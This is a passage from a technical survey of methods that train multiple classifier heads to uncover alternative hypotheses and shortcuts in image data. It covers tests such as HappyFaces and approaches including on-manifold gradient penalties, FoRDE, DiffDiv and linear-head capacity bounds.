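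Failing the test doesn't prove that a difference is meaningless, either. On the tissue images, the same kinds of change lowered the accuracy of a robust network from 76.1% to 45.8%. Blur can erase the grain of a tumor or the thin drain in a chest X-ray, and both are properties that a person can name. The test works best for properties that should survive the change, such as whether the animal is a cow. (Smoothness can also serve as a constraint during training, instead of a check afterward.)

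### Training the heads again

Another test repeats the entire training from new random weights and checks whether the new heads dispute the same photographs. (The agreement score is different, because it trains new networks on the labels of one existing head.)

If the heads disagree on half of 400 photographs in each of two unrelated runs, about 100 photographs will be in both sets by chance. The photographs must also be ones the heads were not trained on. D-BAT trains the heads to disagree on every unlabeled photograph, so two runs could overlap completely on those training photographs whatever features the heads use.

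The test is good at exposing memorized noise and bugs, which depend on the random starting weights, but poor at exposing adversarial features. Ilyas and colleagues argue that independently trained networks learn similar non-robust features, which would explain why an attack on one network often works on another. In their experiments, the network designs that learned best from the mislabeled-looking images were also the ones the original attacks fooled most often.

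A meaningful difference can fail to recur across runs if the data contain more than two concepts. Suppose that every cow was photographed in summer and every camel in winter. One run might produce a head that uses the ground and another that uses the animal, while a second run might produce heads that use the ground and the season. The heads would disagree on different photographs in each run, even though both runs had found a difference that a person could name.

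### Attribution maps

Lee and colleagues suggest automatically comparing each head's heat map, or attribution map, with existing outlines of the objects in an image, so that nobody has to inspect the maps individually.

Maps can show signs of adversarial features. For a scan of a right kidney, Mouton and colleagues found that an ordinary network's map looked almost like noise and changed markedly after a tiny adversarial change to the scan. A robust network's map concentrated on the relevant anatomy and stayed stable.

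A noisy map may accurately show what a head uses. Ilyas and colleagues argue that if a model relies on non-robust features, no explanation can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. In that case, methods that tidy maps may hide features that matter to the prediction.

A clean map shows which part of the image a head uses, but not which property of that part. The texture of a cow's hide and the outline of its body occupy many of the same pixels, so two heads can have nearly the same map and still rely on different properties. Classifiers can also have different maps but behave the same on the data, as in the work of Anders and colleagues.

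### The most contested photographs

A person can also look at the photographs on which the heads differ most. Lee and colleagues rank photographs by the sum, over all pairs of heads, of |f<sub>i</sub>(x) − f<sub>j</sub>(x)|, the distance between two heads' predictions. In the example, the top-ranked photographs for the animal pair would show only cows on sand and camels on grass, which most people would notice quickly. The top-ranked photographs for the pattern pair would include every combination of animal and ground.

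A few photographs can mislead, because any two differ in many ways. Leask and colleagues needed only two for their tank experiment, but they already knew that brightness and tanks were the likely explanations. Someone without that knowledge might have blamed the season, the kind of tree or the distance from the camera.

In a stricter version, the person would name the property and then predict how the heads split on 20 more contested photographs. Someone who was guessing would get 15 or more right only about 2% of the time. Success would show that the person had found a property that correlates with the disagreement, though the heads might be using a different one. Failure could mean that the difference is meaningless or that the person lacks the right expertise. For example, a pathologist might recognize a pattern in tissue slides that looks random to everyone else.

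Isolating the fine detail and showing it separately may not help. Zhang and colleagues took the fine detail from photographs that had misled the ordinary network and combined it with the coarse content of photographs the network had classified correctly. The new images received the earlier wrong label in only 0.17% of cases. The detail misled the network only in combination with the photograph it came from, so there may be no separate pattern for a person to learn.

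### Known attributes and the HappyFaces benchmark

The most direct test compares each head with properties that people have already labeled. Researchers often build datasets for this in which they control the second property. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes photographs of smiling and unsmiling faces with a watermark in the lower right corner. The watermark's opacity is correlated with the smile, and the researchers know the opacity for every image because they set it.

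Such labels can reveal a weak second head that a test of the intended task alone would miss. On Waterbirds, Daniels and colleagues used labeled test data to match one head to the bird and the other to the background. The DivDis heads were 91.0% accurate on the bird and 72.9% on the background, compared with 92.8% and 90.7% for the better version of ACE. The two methods identified birds almost equally well, but the second DivDis head corresponded much less closely to a human concept.

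HappyFaces, a benchmark from the company Aligned AI, is designed mainly for this kind of scoring. Each image shows a face that is smiling or not, with the word "HAPPY" or "SAD" written on it. In the labeled images, every smiling face has the word "HAPPY" and every other face has "SAD", so the labels could stand for the expression or the word. The unlabeled images include some conflicts, such as a smiling face with "SAD" written on it. The share of conflicts is called the mix rate.

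An algorithm must produce one classifier for the expression and one for the word, without labels for the conflicting images. The validation set contains equal numbers of all four combinations. The score is the average accuracy of the two classifiers, each on its own concept.

A score of 0.75 is easy to reach. If both heads read the word, the word classifier is right on every image and the expression classifier is right on the half without a conflict, so they average 0.75. Two heads that are right on images without a conflict and give opposite random labels to the rest also average 0.75, since each is right on half of the conflicts. The score therefore doesn't distinguish identical heads from heads that differ arbitrarily.

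Aligned AI set two targets: the lowest mix rate at which both classifiers exceed 90% accuracy, and the average performance at mix rates from 0% to 30%. Low mix rates are harder because the two concepts give different labels for fewer images. The company's own method scored 0.925 at a mix rate of 10% and averaged 0.903 over the whole range. DivDis works best on these images at a mix rate of about 50%, as its loss would suggest.

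A high score doesn't show which property a head uses. "HAPPY" has five letters and "SAD" has three, so a head that measures only the width of the writing would get a perfect score for the word. A head could also score well by detecting visible teeth instead of a smile.

Scoring on the benchmark also requires knowing both concepts in advance, because it needs validation images labeled for both. Someone who knows the concepts could crop each image and train one classifier on the face and another on the writing, which Aligned AI regards as cheating.

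In most applications, people know only the training labels and perhaps the concept they intended. They may not know that other concepts also fit those labels, or how many do. Suppose that all the smiling faces in the labeled set were also lit from the left. A head that relied on the lighting would differ meaningfully from a head that relied on the word. If the lighting were unrelated to the expression in the validation images, the lighting head would be right about the expression half the time, and the pair would score 0.75. Arbitrary disagreement would give the same score, so only someone who thought to label the lighting could tell that the difference was meaningful.

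## Restricting differences to natural variation in the data

The heads a + n and a − n satisfy the orthogonality penalty because it gives the corner pixel as much weight as the ground. An obvious fix is to count only the directions in which photographs vary. Ross and colleagues originally defined local independence this way, allowing only small steps that stay on the data manifold. To get a formula they could compute, they then assumed that the manifold fills the whole neighborhood of each input, an assumption that the corner pixel violates.

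### The on-manifold loss

In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney and colleagues bring the manifold back through a penalty called the on-manifold loss:

1. Collect unlabeled inputs, ideally of the kind expected in later use, and fit a model of how they vary.
2. For each head f and training input x, project the input gradient ∇f(x) onto the directions that this model allows. Call the result P∇f(x).
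3. Penalize the squared length of the part that the projection removed, |∇f(x) − P∇f(x)|².

The whole loss is then

average training loss + λ<sub>1</sub> · average cos²(∇f<sub>i</sub>, ∇f<sub>j</sub>) + λ<sub>2</sub> · average |∇f<sub>i</sub> − P∇f<sub>i</sub>|²

where λ<sub>1</sub> and λ<sub>2</sub> set the strength of the two penalties.

The simplest model of the variation is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the data vary most. If the method keeps k directions, given by the unit vectors u<sub>1</sub> to u<sub>k</sub>, the projection of a vector v is

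Pv = Σ (u<sub>i</sub> · v) u<sub>i</sub>

PCA allows the same directions for every image. A variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that compresses each image into a few numbers and reconstructs the image from them, lets the directions vary. To project a gradient at image x, Teney and colleagues pass it through the VAE's layers, replacing each layer with its linear approximation at x. Because the approximation depends on x, the allowed directions can change from image to image, as they do on a curved manifold.

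In the example with ground a, animal b and corner pixel n, suppose the unlabeled photographs include every combination of ground and animal. PCA then keeps the directions for a and b and drops the one for n, so projecting a gradient sets its n entry to zero.

| Head | Gradient | After projection | On-manifold loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | 0 |
| b | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | 0 |
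| a + n | (1, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 0) | 1 |
| a − n | (1, 0, −1) | (1, 0, 0) | 1 |

Both pairs have orthogonal gradients, but the on-manifold loss favors the pair a and b.

The loss in effect trains heads to ignore small unnatural changes. If we add faint random noise to a photograph, half of the average squared change in the score of a + n comes from the corner pixel. In general, the share that comes from unnatural directions is |∇f − P∇f|² / |∇f|². *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) uses this relation to prove that, for very small noise, a model's gradient follows the manifold exactly to the extent that the model is robust to changes off it.

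Ordinary training doesn't ensure that a network's gradients follow the natural variation in the data. In *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) measured the fraction of a gradient's length that lies along directions of natural variation. For a random vector in d dimensions, of which k are natural, this fraction is about √(k/d). The gradients of trained networks exceeded this level on all six datasets, but under standard training the fraction fell as the networks fitted the labels more closely. For a digit classifier, the part of the gradient outside these directions looked like unrelated specks.

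### Satisfying the loss with a small gradient

The on-manifold loss has a gap of its own. Like the dot product, it shrinks when the gradient gets shorter, and the squared cosine does nothing to prevent this. Take this function of the ground:

s = 1.45a − 0.45a³

The function s outputs 1 on grass and −1 on sand, with a slope of only 0.1 at both points. The heads s + 0.1n and s − 0.1n therefore fit the training labels, and their gradients there, (0.1, 0, 0.1) and (0.1, 0, −0.1), are orthogonal. Each head has an on-manifold loss of just 0.01, although both label every natural photograph by the ground it shows.

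Dividing the loss by the squared length of the gradient would raise the loss to 0.5 for both heads, however short their gradients were. Another fix is to project the gradients before comparing them. Both heads then have the projected gradient (0.1, 0, 0), and the squared cosine is 1, as for identical heads. Ross and colleagues had proposed this hard projection. It worked for linear heads, but it failed with nonlinear networks in early experiments by Teney and colleagues because the independence objective became too difficult to optimize. Teney and colleagues chose the softer penalty because it was easy to train and tolerated an imperfect model of the manifold. Their experiments don't test specifically for the short-gradient solution.

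### Results on the collages

Teney and colleagues tested the loss on the four-tile collages, with networks of only eight hidden units. They adjusted the images to suit the assumption that the data lie on a smooth manifold, for example by replacing nearly black pixels with faint noise. To match the estimated 24 dimensions of variation, they fitted a PCA with 24 directions and a VAE that compresses each collage into 24 numbers.

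The table lists the accuracy, in percent, of the best head on each test set. As before, only one tile predicts the label in each set.

| Training | Heads | MNIST | SVHN | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8 | 99.8 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 62.5 |
| Squared cosine only | 8 | 99.7 | 50.4 | 51.5 | 50.2 | 63.0 |
| Dot product only | 8 | 99.5 | 53.5 | 53.3 | 50.5 | 64.2 |
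| Squared cosine only | 1,024 | 99.5 | 58.1 | 66.8 | 63.0 | 71.9 |
| Dot product only | 128 | 98.7 | 84.9 | 71.6 | 61.5 | 79.2 |
| Squared cosine and PCA | 8 | 97.3 | 69.8 | 62.2 | 60.0 | 72.3 |
| Squared cosine and VAE | 8 | 96.5 | 85.1 | 61.1 | 62.1 | 76.2 |
| The same, then fine-tuned | 8 | 99.7 | 90.9 | 81.4 | 67.4 | 84.8 |
| Ceiling: trained on test-type data | – | 99.9 | 92.4 | 80.8 | 68.6 | 85.5 |

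With eight heads and no on-manifold loss, the squared cosine improved on ordinary training by only half a point, because each head relied on one pixel or a few. With the on-manifold loss, the pixels each head was sensitive to formed whole regions of the collage, even though these networks have no built-in bias toward neighboring pixels. Single pixels rarely change by themselves in natural images, so the gradient of a head that depends on one points mostly off the manifold.

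The on-manifold loss with a VAE raised the average from 63.0% to 76.2%. This is still three points below the 128 heads trained with the dot product alone, which did much better on clothes. Before fine-tuning, the main benefit is that far fewer heads are needed. This helps in the second stage of the plan, because a person can examine eight heads much more easily than 128.

The VAE's advantage over PCA came almost entirely from the house numbers. Teney and colleagues attribute it to natural images lying on a curved manifold, which PCA can only approximate with straight directions.

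Fine-tuning added another 8.6 points. This stage drops both penalties and assigns each pixel of each image to the head with the largest gradient at that pixel. Each head then trains on its own pixels, with the rest replaced by values from other images. This keeps the heads different while letting training focus on fitting the labels. Dropping the on-manifold loss alone did not significantly change accuracy, so the improvement seems to come from dropping the penalty that keeps the gradients orthogonal.

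The collages suit this procedure unusually well because each concept has its own tile. In a photograph of a cow, coat color and body outline share many pixels, so dividing the pixels among the heads wouldn't separate the two properties. The 84.8% is therefore weaker evidence about ordinary photographs than the improvement from 63.0% to 76.2%.

Teney and colleagues also merged the pixels of the two best heads, trained a new network on the combined set, and repeated the process. After three rounds, the average was 85.4%, almost the ceiling. Averaging the heads' predictions instead failed.

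### Why more heads stop helping

Four heads were enough for accuracy well above chance on all four tiles. Results stayed good up to 24 heads, and accuracy fell with more. This is consistent with the geometry, since a 24-dimensional space can contain at most 24 mutually orthogonal gradients. A 25th head's gradient has to overlap with the others or point off the manifold, and the loss penalizes both.

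On the collages, training more heads than the manifold has dimensions lowered the accuracy of the best heads. Mucsányi and colleagues see no problem with training that many, arguing that extra heads can still add diversity even though perfect orthogonality is impossible. That may be true for some datasets.

The limit of 24 is also an upper bound on the number of heads, and is a poor guide to the number of concepts. The collages have 24 dimensions of variation but only four tiles that predict the label. As the number of heads grew, the heads learned finer-grained features, such as parts of a tile.

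### The data behind the manifold

The on-manifold loss needs unlabeled data, so it loses an advantage that gradient penalties seemed to have over DivDis and D-BAT. For the collages, Teney and colleagues fitted the PCA and VAE to the training and test images together, without labels, so that the data covered all combinations of the four tiles.

Without those combinations, every photograph in the small example would show a cow on grass or a camel on sand. Then a and b would always change together, and PCA would find one direction of variation, (1, 1, 0). Projecting the gradient of head a onto it gives (0.5, 0.5, 0), and the on-manifold loss is 0.5. Head b has the same loss, while the head (a + b)/2, which mixes ground and animal, has a loss of zero. The penalty would thus discourage separating the two concepts. Real photographs are less constrained than this, since grass and cows each vary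 in ways unrelated to the other.

A few conflicting photographs may not be enough either. If 5% of the unlabeled photographs show a cow on sand or a camel on grass, and cows and camels are equally common, the data have 19 times as much variance along a + b as along a − b. A PCA that keeps only the directions with the most variance could discard a − b, which distinguishes ground from animal.

As in their earlier collage experiments, Teney and colleagues picked the best head for each tile using test labels, so the scores are upper bounds.

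For more complex images, a useful model of the manifold may be hard to fit. Bordt and colleagues note that the best autoencoders of this type need almost as many numbers to encode an image as it has pixels. If a model allows nearly every direction, even a random gradient counts as natural and the penalty excludes almost nothing. A model that allows few directions excludes more, but may also lose the fine detail that a pathologist looks for.

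### Natural directions that don't matter

Natural photographs can vary along a direction that is irrelevant to the label. Let c be the brightness of the sky, which varies between −0.5 and 0.5 and is unrelated to the animal or the ground. The heads a + c and a − c have orthogonal gradients, and their on-manifold loss is zero because brightness varies naturally. On every photograph of plain grass or plain sand, c is too small to reverse the sign of a, so both heads predict the label associated with the ground.

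Unlike the corner pixel, brightness affects the training loss. If the heads' scores are log-odds and c is 0.5 or −0.5 with equal probability, the average cross-entropy is 0.34 for a + c and 0.31 for a alone. Such a small increase may not outweigh a strong diversity penalty. On data with 24 dimensions of variation, up to 24 heads could still share one real feature and differ only in irrelevant directions, so the constraint removes most, but not all, meaningless solutions.

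Srinivas and colleagues identify a stricter standard. They prove that the gradients of the best possible classifier lie only along the natural directions that carry information about the label, which they call the signal manifold. If cats and dogs appear in front of the same variety of backgrounds, the background is on the data manifold but not the signal manifold. In the training photographs of cows and camels, both the ground and the animal carry information about the label, so this standard would keep a and b and exclude c. Applying it would require knowing which parts of each image are relevant, which the theorem assumes is known.

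### FoRDE: weighting directions by their variance

*Input-Gradient Space Particle Inference for Neural Network Ensembles* (Trinh, Heinonen and colleagues, 2023) presents First-order Repulsive Deep Ensembles (FoRDE), a method that also compares input gradients but lets them differ in any direction. It pushes gradients apart more strongly along directions in which the data vary more. The method is meant to produce an ensemble that stays accurate on corrupted images, rather than a set of hypotheses to choose from.

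For each training image, FoRDE takes every network's gradient for the correct class and scales it to length 1. If s and s′ are two of these gradients, their similarity is

exp( −Σ λ<sub>d</sub> (u<sub>d</sub> · (s − s′))² / 2h )

The u<sub>d</sub> are the PCA directions of the training images, λ<sub>d</sub> is the variance along each one, and h adapts during training to the typical distance between gradients. The updates push similar networks apart, as in D'Angelo and Fortuin's repulsive ensembles, but using gradients instead of weights or outputs. Because the gradients have a fixed length, differing more along one direction leaves them less room to differ along others. The networks should therefore come to depend more on high-variance directions.

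Trinh and colleagues trained ensembles of ten ResNet-18 networks and tested them on clean images and on images with 19 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Ensemble | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, corrupted | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.3 | 78.1 | 81.8 | 54.3 |
| Squared-cosine penalty of Ross and colleagues | 96.4 | 78.2 | 81.9 | 54.4 |
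| FoRDE, equal weights | 96.3 | 78.0 | 82.1 | 54.1 |
| FoRDE, PCA weights | 96.1 | 80.5 | 81.4 | 56.1 |
| FoRDE, mixture of both weights | 96.4 | 79.1 | 82.1 | 55.3 |

Repulsion with equal weights did not improve performance on corrupted images. The improvement of about two points came with the PCA weights, which slightly reduced performance on clean images. The improvement therefore depends on which directions the networks use, not only on how much they differ. On a larger dataset, TinyImageNet, the improvement over an ordinary ensemble was only 0.4 points. Training took about three times as long as for an ordinary ensemble.

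An ordinary ensemble trained to favor first-layer weights along the same high-variance directions reached 78.7% accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. FoRDE reached 80.5%, and Trinh and colleagues argue that this further improvement comes from combining the same preference with networks that learn complementary patterns.

FoRDE's similarity depends on correlations in the data used for PCA. If cows are always on grass and camels always on sand, only the direction (1, 1, 0) has any variance. The heads a and b have gradients (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), whose difference, (1, −1, 0), is perpendicular to that direction. The sum in the formula is therefore zero and the similarity is 1, the value for identical heads. FoRDE also correctly gives a + n and a − n a similarity of 1, so here it cannot distinguish the pair we want, a and b, from that one. If the PCA used photographs with every combination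 of ground and animal, the similarity of a and b would fall to 0.37 with h = 1, and that of a + n and a − n would stay at 1.

The corruption tests don't address this problem, because they add noise and blur to familiar images instead of breaking a link between two concepts. High variance also doesn't guarantee robustness. FoRDE with PCA weights did better than an ordinary ensemble on most kinds of corruption but worse on changes in contrast.

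### DiffDiv: disagreement on generated images

*Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles* (Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2023) returns to comparing predictions, partly because gradient methods may struggle when two features occupy the same part of an image. Its method, DiffDiv, generates the unlabeled images that researchers would have to collect for DivDis and D-BAT.

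DiffDiv first trains a diffusion model on the training images. The model learns to remove noise from images and can then create new ones by starting from pure noise. Next, DiffDiv trains an ensemble to fit the labels of the real images and disagree on 3,000 generated ones. This works only if the diffusion model recombines features that always occurred together in training, for instance by producing a cow on sand after seeing cows only on grass.

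Scimeca and colleagues tested this on three datasets in which every listed property matched the label on all training images:

- ColorDSprites, simple shapes that vary in color, orientation, size and shape;
- UTKFace, faces labeled by ethnicity, gender and age;
- CelebA, celebrity faces labeled by skin tone and whether the face is oval.

The generators produced new combinations, such as hearts in colors that hearts never had in training, but how often they did so depended on how long they had trained. Early in training, ColorDSprites images had many new combinations but didn't resemble the data well. In a middle period, which Scimeca and colleagues call "originative", new combinations were less common but the images were more realistic. With further training, the generator reproduced the data almost perfectly, including the correlations, so a generator that matches the data more closely can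 be less useful for this purpose.

They measured this with a classifier trained on the full dataset, which contains every combination of properties. They suggest instead stopping the generator's training where the ensemble gains the most diversity for the least loss of accuracy, because someone who had the full dataset wouldn't need the generator.

They trained ensembles of 100 ResNet-18 networks with five diversity objectives, including the mutual information objective from DivDis. Without a diversity objective, every network used the same shortcut, and average accuracy was 100% on ColorDSprites, 92.0% on UTKFace and 85.7% on CelebA. The table compares generated images with real images in which the properties were uncorrelated. It shows how many networks stopped using the shortcut, and the ensemble's average accuracy, for the objective that moved the most networks off the shortcut.

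| Dataset | Shortcut | Left it, generated images | Accuracy | Left it, real images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ColorDSprites | color | 11 of 100 | 78.6% | 16 of 100 | 72.9% |
| UTKFace | ethnicity | 23 of 100 | 81.6% | 38 of 100 | 84.7% |
| CelebA | skin tone | 9 of 100 | 65.0% | 14 of 100 | 72.4% |

Scimeca and colleagues conclude that DiffDiv is sufficient to remove dependence on shortcuts. The results support a weaker claim, since in every test at least 77 of the 100 networks still used the shortcut. The two-stage plan needs only one good head. But some of the networks that stopped using the shortcut may not be good, because each network was counted as using whichever property it predicted best on special test sets, even if it predicted none well.

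The lower accuracy supports the same conclusion. Scimeca and colleagues measured it on images where every property matched the label, so a network that stopped using the shortcut could still score well if it learned another property properly, which many evidently didn't. On test images where only the other properties predicted the label, the ensembles' accuracy rose by 0.5 to 8.2 points, depending on the dataset and objective.

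The objective also mattered. With mutual information and generated images, only six networks avoided the shortcut on ColorDSprites, two on UTKFace and none on CelebA. On general measures of output diversity, generated images almost always scored within 5% of real ones. But on UTKFace, 38 networks avoided the shortcut with real images and only 23 with generated ones, a difference that mostly doesn't show up in those scores.

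DiffDiv also depends on its generator to recombine features that occur together in the training data. If every generated cow still stands on grass, the ensemble has no image on which the animal and the ground conflict. Generated images may also contain faint traces that real photographs lack, so a head could learn to tell generated images from real ones and still use the shortcut on every real image. Such traces are more likely if the generator is undertrained, which is a risk because DiffDiv relies on stopping the generator's training early.

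Scimeca and colleagues also used real recombined images to choose the weight of each diversity objective, so the results don't show how well DiffDiv works for someone who has no such images.

Generated images can be more effective when someone already knows the shortcut. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) describes a generator that edits a suspected property, such as the view from which an X-ray was taken. Training a diagnostic model on the edited images reduced a measure of shortcut reliance from 0.593 to 0.115 under the strongest bias. Duplicating rare cases, or cropping and rotating the images, left reliance higher. The edits depend on strong assumptions that real data probably violate, and a person has to suspect the right property first.

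## Pretrained features, architecture and limited head capacity

The dataset detector described earlier satisfies D-BAT by copying head 1 on photographs from the training camera and reversing it on photographs from the other camera. Now suppose that a head receives only two features from a frozen pretrained network, the ground a and the camera d, and outputs a weighted sum of them plus a constant. No weights can reproduce the detector's rule, because the weight on a would have to be positive for one camera and negative for the other. If the frozen network also supplies the animal b, and ground and animal conflict on every unlabeled photograph, the head can fit the training labels and reverse head 1 only by giving b more weight than a.

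A linear head can only reweight the features its extractor supplies. This rules out many meaningless differences, but it can also rule out the intended hypothesis.

### Counting what a linear head can do

Let L(N, d) be the number of ways in which a linear head with d features and a constant can label N photographs with two classes. To find it, add one photograph at a time:

1. Every labeling of the first N photographs extends to the new one in at least one way, since the new photograph falls on one side of the decision boundary.
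2. A labeling extends in both ways if the boundary can pass exactly through the new photograph without changing the other labels. A tiny shift then puts the photograph on either side.
3. A boundary that has to pass through a fixed point has one less degree of freedom, so L(N, d − 1) labelings extend in both ways.

Therefore L(N + 1, d) = L(N, d) + L(N, d − 1), which gives

L(N, d) = 2 · [ C(N − 1, 0) + C(N − 1, 1) + … + C(N − 1, d) ]

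where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. This standard result is known as Cover's counting theorem. It assumes that the photographs' features don't line up in special ways, and if they do, the head can produce even fewer labelings. The table applies it to the hundred photographs of the earlier examples.

| Features | Labelings available to a linear head | Share of all 2<sup>100</sup> labelings |
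|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9,902 | one in 1.3 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
| 10 | 3.5 × 10<sup>13</sup> | one in 3.6 × 10<sup>16</sup> |
| 25 | 5.4 × 10<sup>23</sup> | one in 2.4 million |
| 49 | 6.3 × 10<sup>29</sup> | half |
| 99 or more | 1.3 × 10<sup>30</sup> | all |

Atanov, Filatov and colleagues (2022) similarly point out in *Task Discovery* that linear heads can produce every labeling only if there are about as many features as images. Pretrained networks often supply a thousand features or more, so the heads can label a small unlabeled set in any way. With 1,024 features, a linear head can produce every labeling of 1,025 images and half of the labelings of 2,050. With 10,000 images, it can produce fewer than one in 10<sup>1,500</sup> of the labelings. Labeled images also count toward these totals, and because their labels are fixed, the head has less freedom in labeling the rest.

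Making a head linear is not enough to stop it from memorizing camera grain. The head that memorized the grain computes a weighted sum of the ground and the 10,000 pixels of grain, so a linear head with access to those pixels could do the same. A pretrained extractor prevents this if it discards the grain or supplies far fewer features than there are photographs.

A linear head can also miss a concept even though the features determine it. Suppose the extractor outputs the ground a and a feature m that is 1 if the animal suits the ground and −1 if it doesn't. The animal is then the product am, which no weighted sum of a and m can reproduce. A head with a hidden layer could compute the product, but it could also compute the dataset detector's rule.

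DivDis uses linear heads, but this count doesn't limit them because DivDis also trains the extractor. The extractor can rearrange the photographs in its feature space so that a linear head can separate them in almost any way. It can also copy one feature into several channels, as discussed earlier.

### Why critics need limited capacity

Methods that use disagreement to estimate a classifier's error on new data depend on the same restriction. The error bound of Pagliardini and colleagues is a maximum over all the hypotheses the network can express, so a smaller set of hypotheses can lower the bound but cannot raise it.

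Rosenfeld and Garg's disagreement discrepancy, from 2023, is based on a second classifier called a critic. The critic learns to agree with the original classifier on data from the training distribution (the source) and to disagree with it on the target data. The discrepancy is the share of target inputs on which the two disagree, minus the share of source inputs on which they disagree. If the critic were the true labeling, these shares would be the classifier's two error rates, so

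target error = source error + discrepancy with the true labeling

The true labeling of the target data is unknown, so the method substitutes the largest discrepancy a critic can achieve. Apart from sampling error, the bound holds if the true labeling's discrepancy is no larger than the critic's.

For example, suppose a classifier is wrong on 5% of source inputs, and the best linear critic disagrees with it on 2% of source inputs and 32% of target inputs. The bound on the target error is then 5% + (32% − 2%) = 35%. A critic that can fit any labeling would disagree on none of the source inputs and all of the target inputs, which gives a useless bound of 105%. Rosenfeld and Garg therefore use linear critics on the network's own features. The bound can be too low if the true labeling differs from the classifier in a way that no linear critic can express.

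Detectron, a test for harmful shifts in data by Ginsberg and colleagues, compares two samples instead. It trains critics to disagree with a classifier on a new sample while agreeing with it on the training data, then repeats this with a sample known to come from the training distribution. If the critics disagree much more on the new sample, the data have probably shifted. Critics that could fit any labeling would disagree completely on both samples, so the comparison could not detect a shift.

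### Labelings that networks find easy

Restricting the heads removes most labelings but doesn't determine which of the remaining ones training will find. The agreement score, the earlier test for arbitrary labelings, helps predict this. It requires no labels for the new images on which the two networks are compared. Atanov and colleagues caution that a high score doesn't guarantee correct predictions, because two networks can agree and both be wrong.

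Task Discovery searches for labelings with high scores:

1. A "task network" labels the images.
2. Two new networks train on those labels for 50 steps, from different random weights.
3. The method measures how much the two networks agree on other images.
4. It works backward through the whole training process to find how the task network should change to increase the agreement, and repeats.

Another term keeps the labelings different from one another. On CIFAR-10, the search produced 32 labelings that a ResNet-18 learns about as consistently as human categories. On average, any two were about as unrelated as two labelings can be. Some seemed to separate images by color, such as blue sky or water from orange. Even when the labels came from a network with random weights, other networks learned them with a score of about 0.85, similar to human categories.

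Atanov and colleagues also give an example with a known rule. An image belongs to class 1 if the green value of one particular pixel is above a threshold, and to class 0 otherwise. The task's agreement score is about 0.98, and a trained network labels 96% of new images correctly. Its accuracy barely changes when noise replaces all the other pixels, but falls to chance when only that pixel is randomized. A person shown examples of both classes would probably find no pattern.

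Unlike the black corner pixel, this one varies in natural images, and a person who knew the rule could name it. But no one could have meant that property by the label "cow". Two heads that used two such pixels would have high agreement scores without having learned anything about animals.

When two labelings agree on every training image, networks tend to learn the one with the higher score. Atanov and colleagues tested this with 10 discovered labelings and 4 human ones. For each pair, they trained on images where the two labelings agreed and tested on images where they differed. The larger the difference in scores, the more consistently the network followed the higher-scoring labeling. When the scores were close, it followed neither. Splitting CIFAR-10 in the same way lowered accuracy on its ten ordinary classes from 78% to 41%, although every image and label stayed the same.

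A diversity objective discourages a second head from learning the same labeling as the first, but the second head still tends to learn labelings that are easy for the network. Many of these may be easier than the human concept, which would explain why the D-BAT and DivDis heads on CIFAR-10 had high agreement scores but did little better than chance on the intended task.

Atanov and colleagues repeated the search with a task network that received features pretrained with SimCLR, which trains a network to give similar features to differently cropped and recolored versions of an image. The discovered labelings then depended less on color and came closer to the human ones, and one grouped vehicles against various backgrounds. The improvement depends on which changes the pretraining teaches a network to ignore. Features that don't vary with color would be a poor choice for traffic lights, and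 Atanov and colleagues warn against including rotations in pretraining if the task depends on the viewing angle.

### Choosing a pretrained network

Benoit and colleagues measured how much the choice of architecture and pretraining matters for D-BAT and DivDis. They compared the convolutional ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16, with several kinds of ImageNet pretraining and with none. One test used Waterbirds with a complete correlation between bird and background, scored by accuracy on the bird and background combination where it was lowest. The other used Office-Home, a dataset of 65 kinds of everyday objects, with training on product pictures and clip art and testing on ordinary photographs.

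| Dataset and method | Best network | Second-best network | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, D-BAT | ResNet-50, labels: 67.7% | ViT-B/16, labels: 57.2% | 10.5 |
| Waterbirds, DivDis | ResNet-50, labels: 70.5% | ResNet-50, MoCo-v2: 49.4% | 21.1 |
| Office-Home, D-BAT | ViT-B/16, labels: 79.2% | ViT-B/16, MAE: 61.9% | 17.3 |
| Office-Home, DivDis | ViT-B/16, labels: 70.7% | ResNet-50, labels: 55.9% | 14.8 |

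"Labels" means that the network learned to predict ImageNet's labels. MoCo-v2 and MAE are ways of pretraining without labels.

No network was best on both datasets. The ViT-B/16 pretrained with labels was best on Office-Home but reached only 22.7% on Waterbirds with DivDis. ImageNet accuracy was also a poor predictor of these results. The MAE network had the highest ImageNet accuracy after fine-tuning, but it was 12 to 32 points behind the best network in all four tests. Another transformer, pretrained with DINO, came third on ImageNet. It reached 61.6% on Office-Home and 47.6% on Waterbirds with D-BAT, but only 10.3% and 11.2% with DivDis.

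The diversity objective helped much more on Waterbirds than on Office-Home. On Waterbirds, ordinary training of the pretrained ResNet-50 gave 30.1%, and D-BAT added 38 points and DivDis 40. Without pretraining, the same network reached 8.6% with ordinary training, 15.0% with D-BAT and 25.0% with DivDis. The high scores came only from combining pretrained features with a diversity objective. On Office-Home, ordinary training of the best transformer already gave 75.9%. D-BAT added 3.3 points, and the best DivDis head was 5.2 points worse.

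Adding heads did not make up for a worse network. Benoit and colleagues took the second-best network in each test and raised the number of heads from two to five. With DivDis, the best head's accuracy stayed between 48.4% and 51.7% on Waterbirds and fell from 55.9% to 53.1% on Office-Home. With D-BAT, the third, fourth and fifth heads did no better than the second on Waterbirds, and the largest gain on Office-Home was 0.7 points.

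Accuracy on Waterbirds declined as the number of DivDis heads increased to 64. Benoit and colleagues suspect that training stops reducing the diversity loss properly beyond about eight heads, because the loss averages over all pairs of heads. The decline may come from this loss, and a method that trains many heads well could still benefit from them. On the four-tile collages, for example, accuracy with the dot-product penalty improved with more models.

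### A reversal between two architectures

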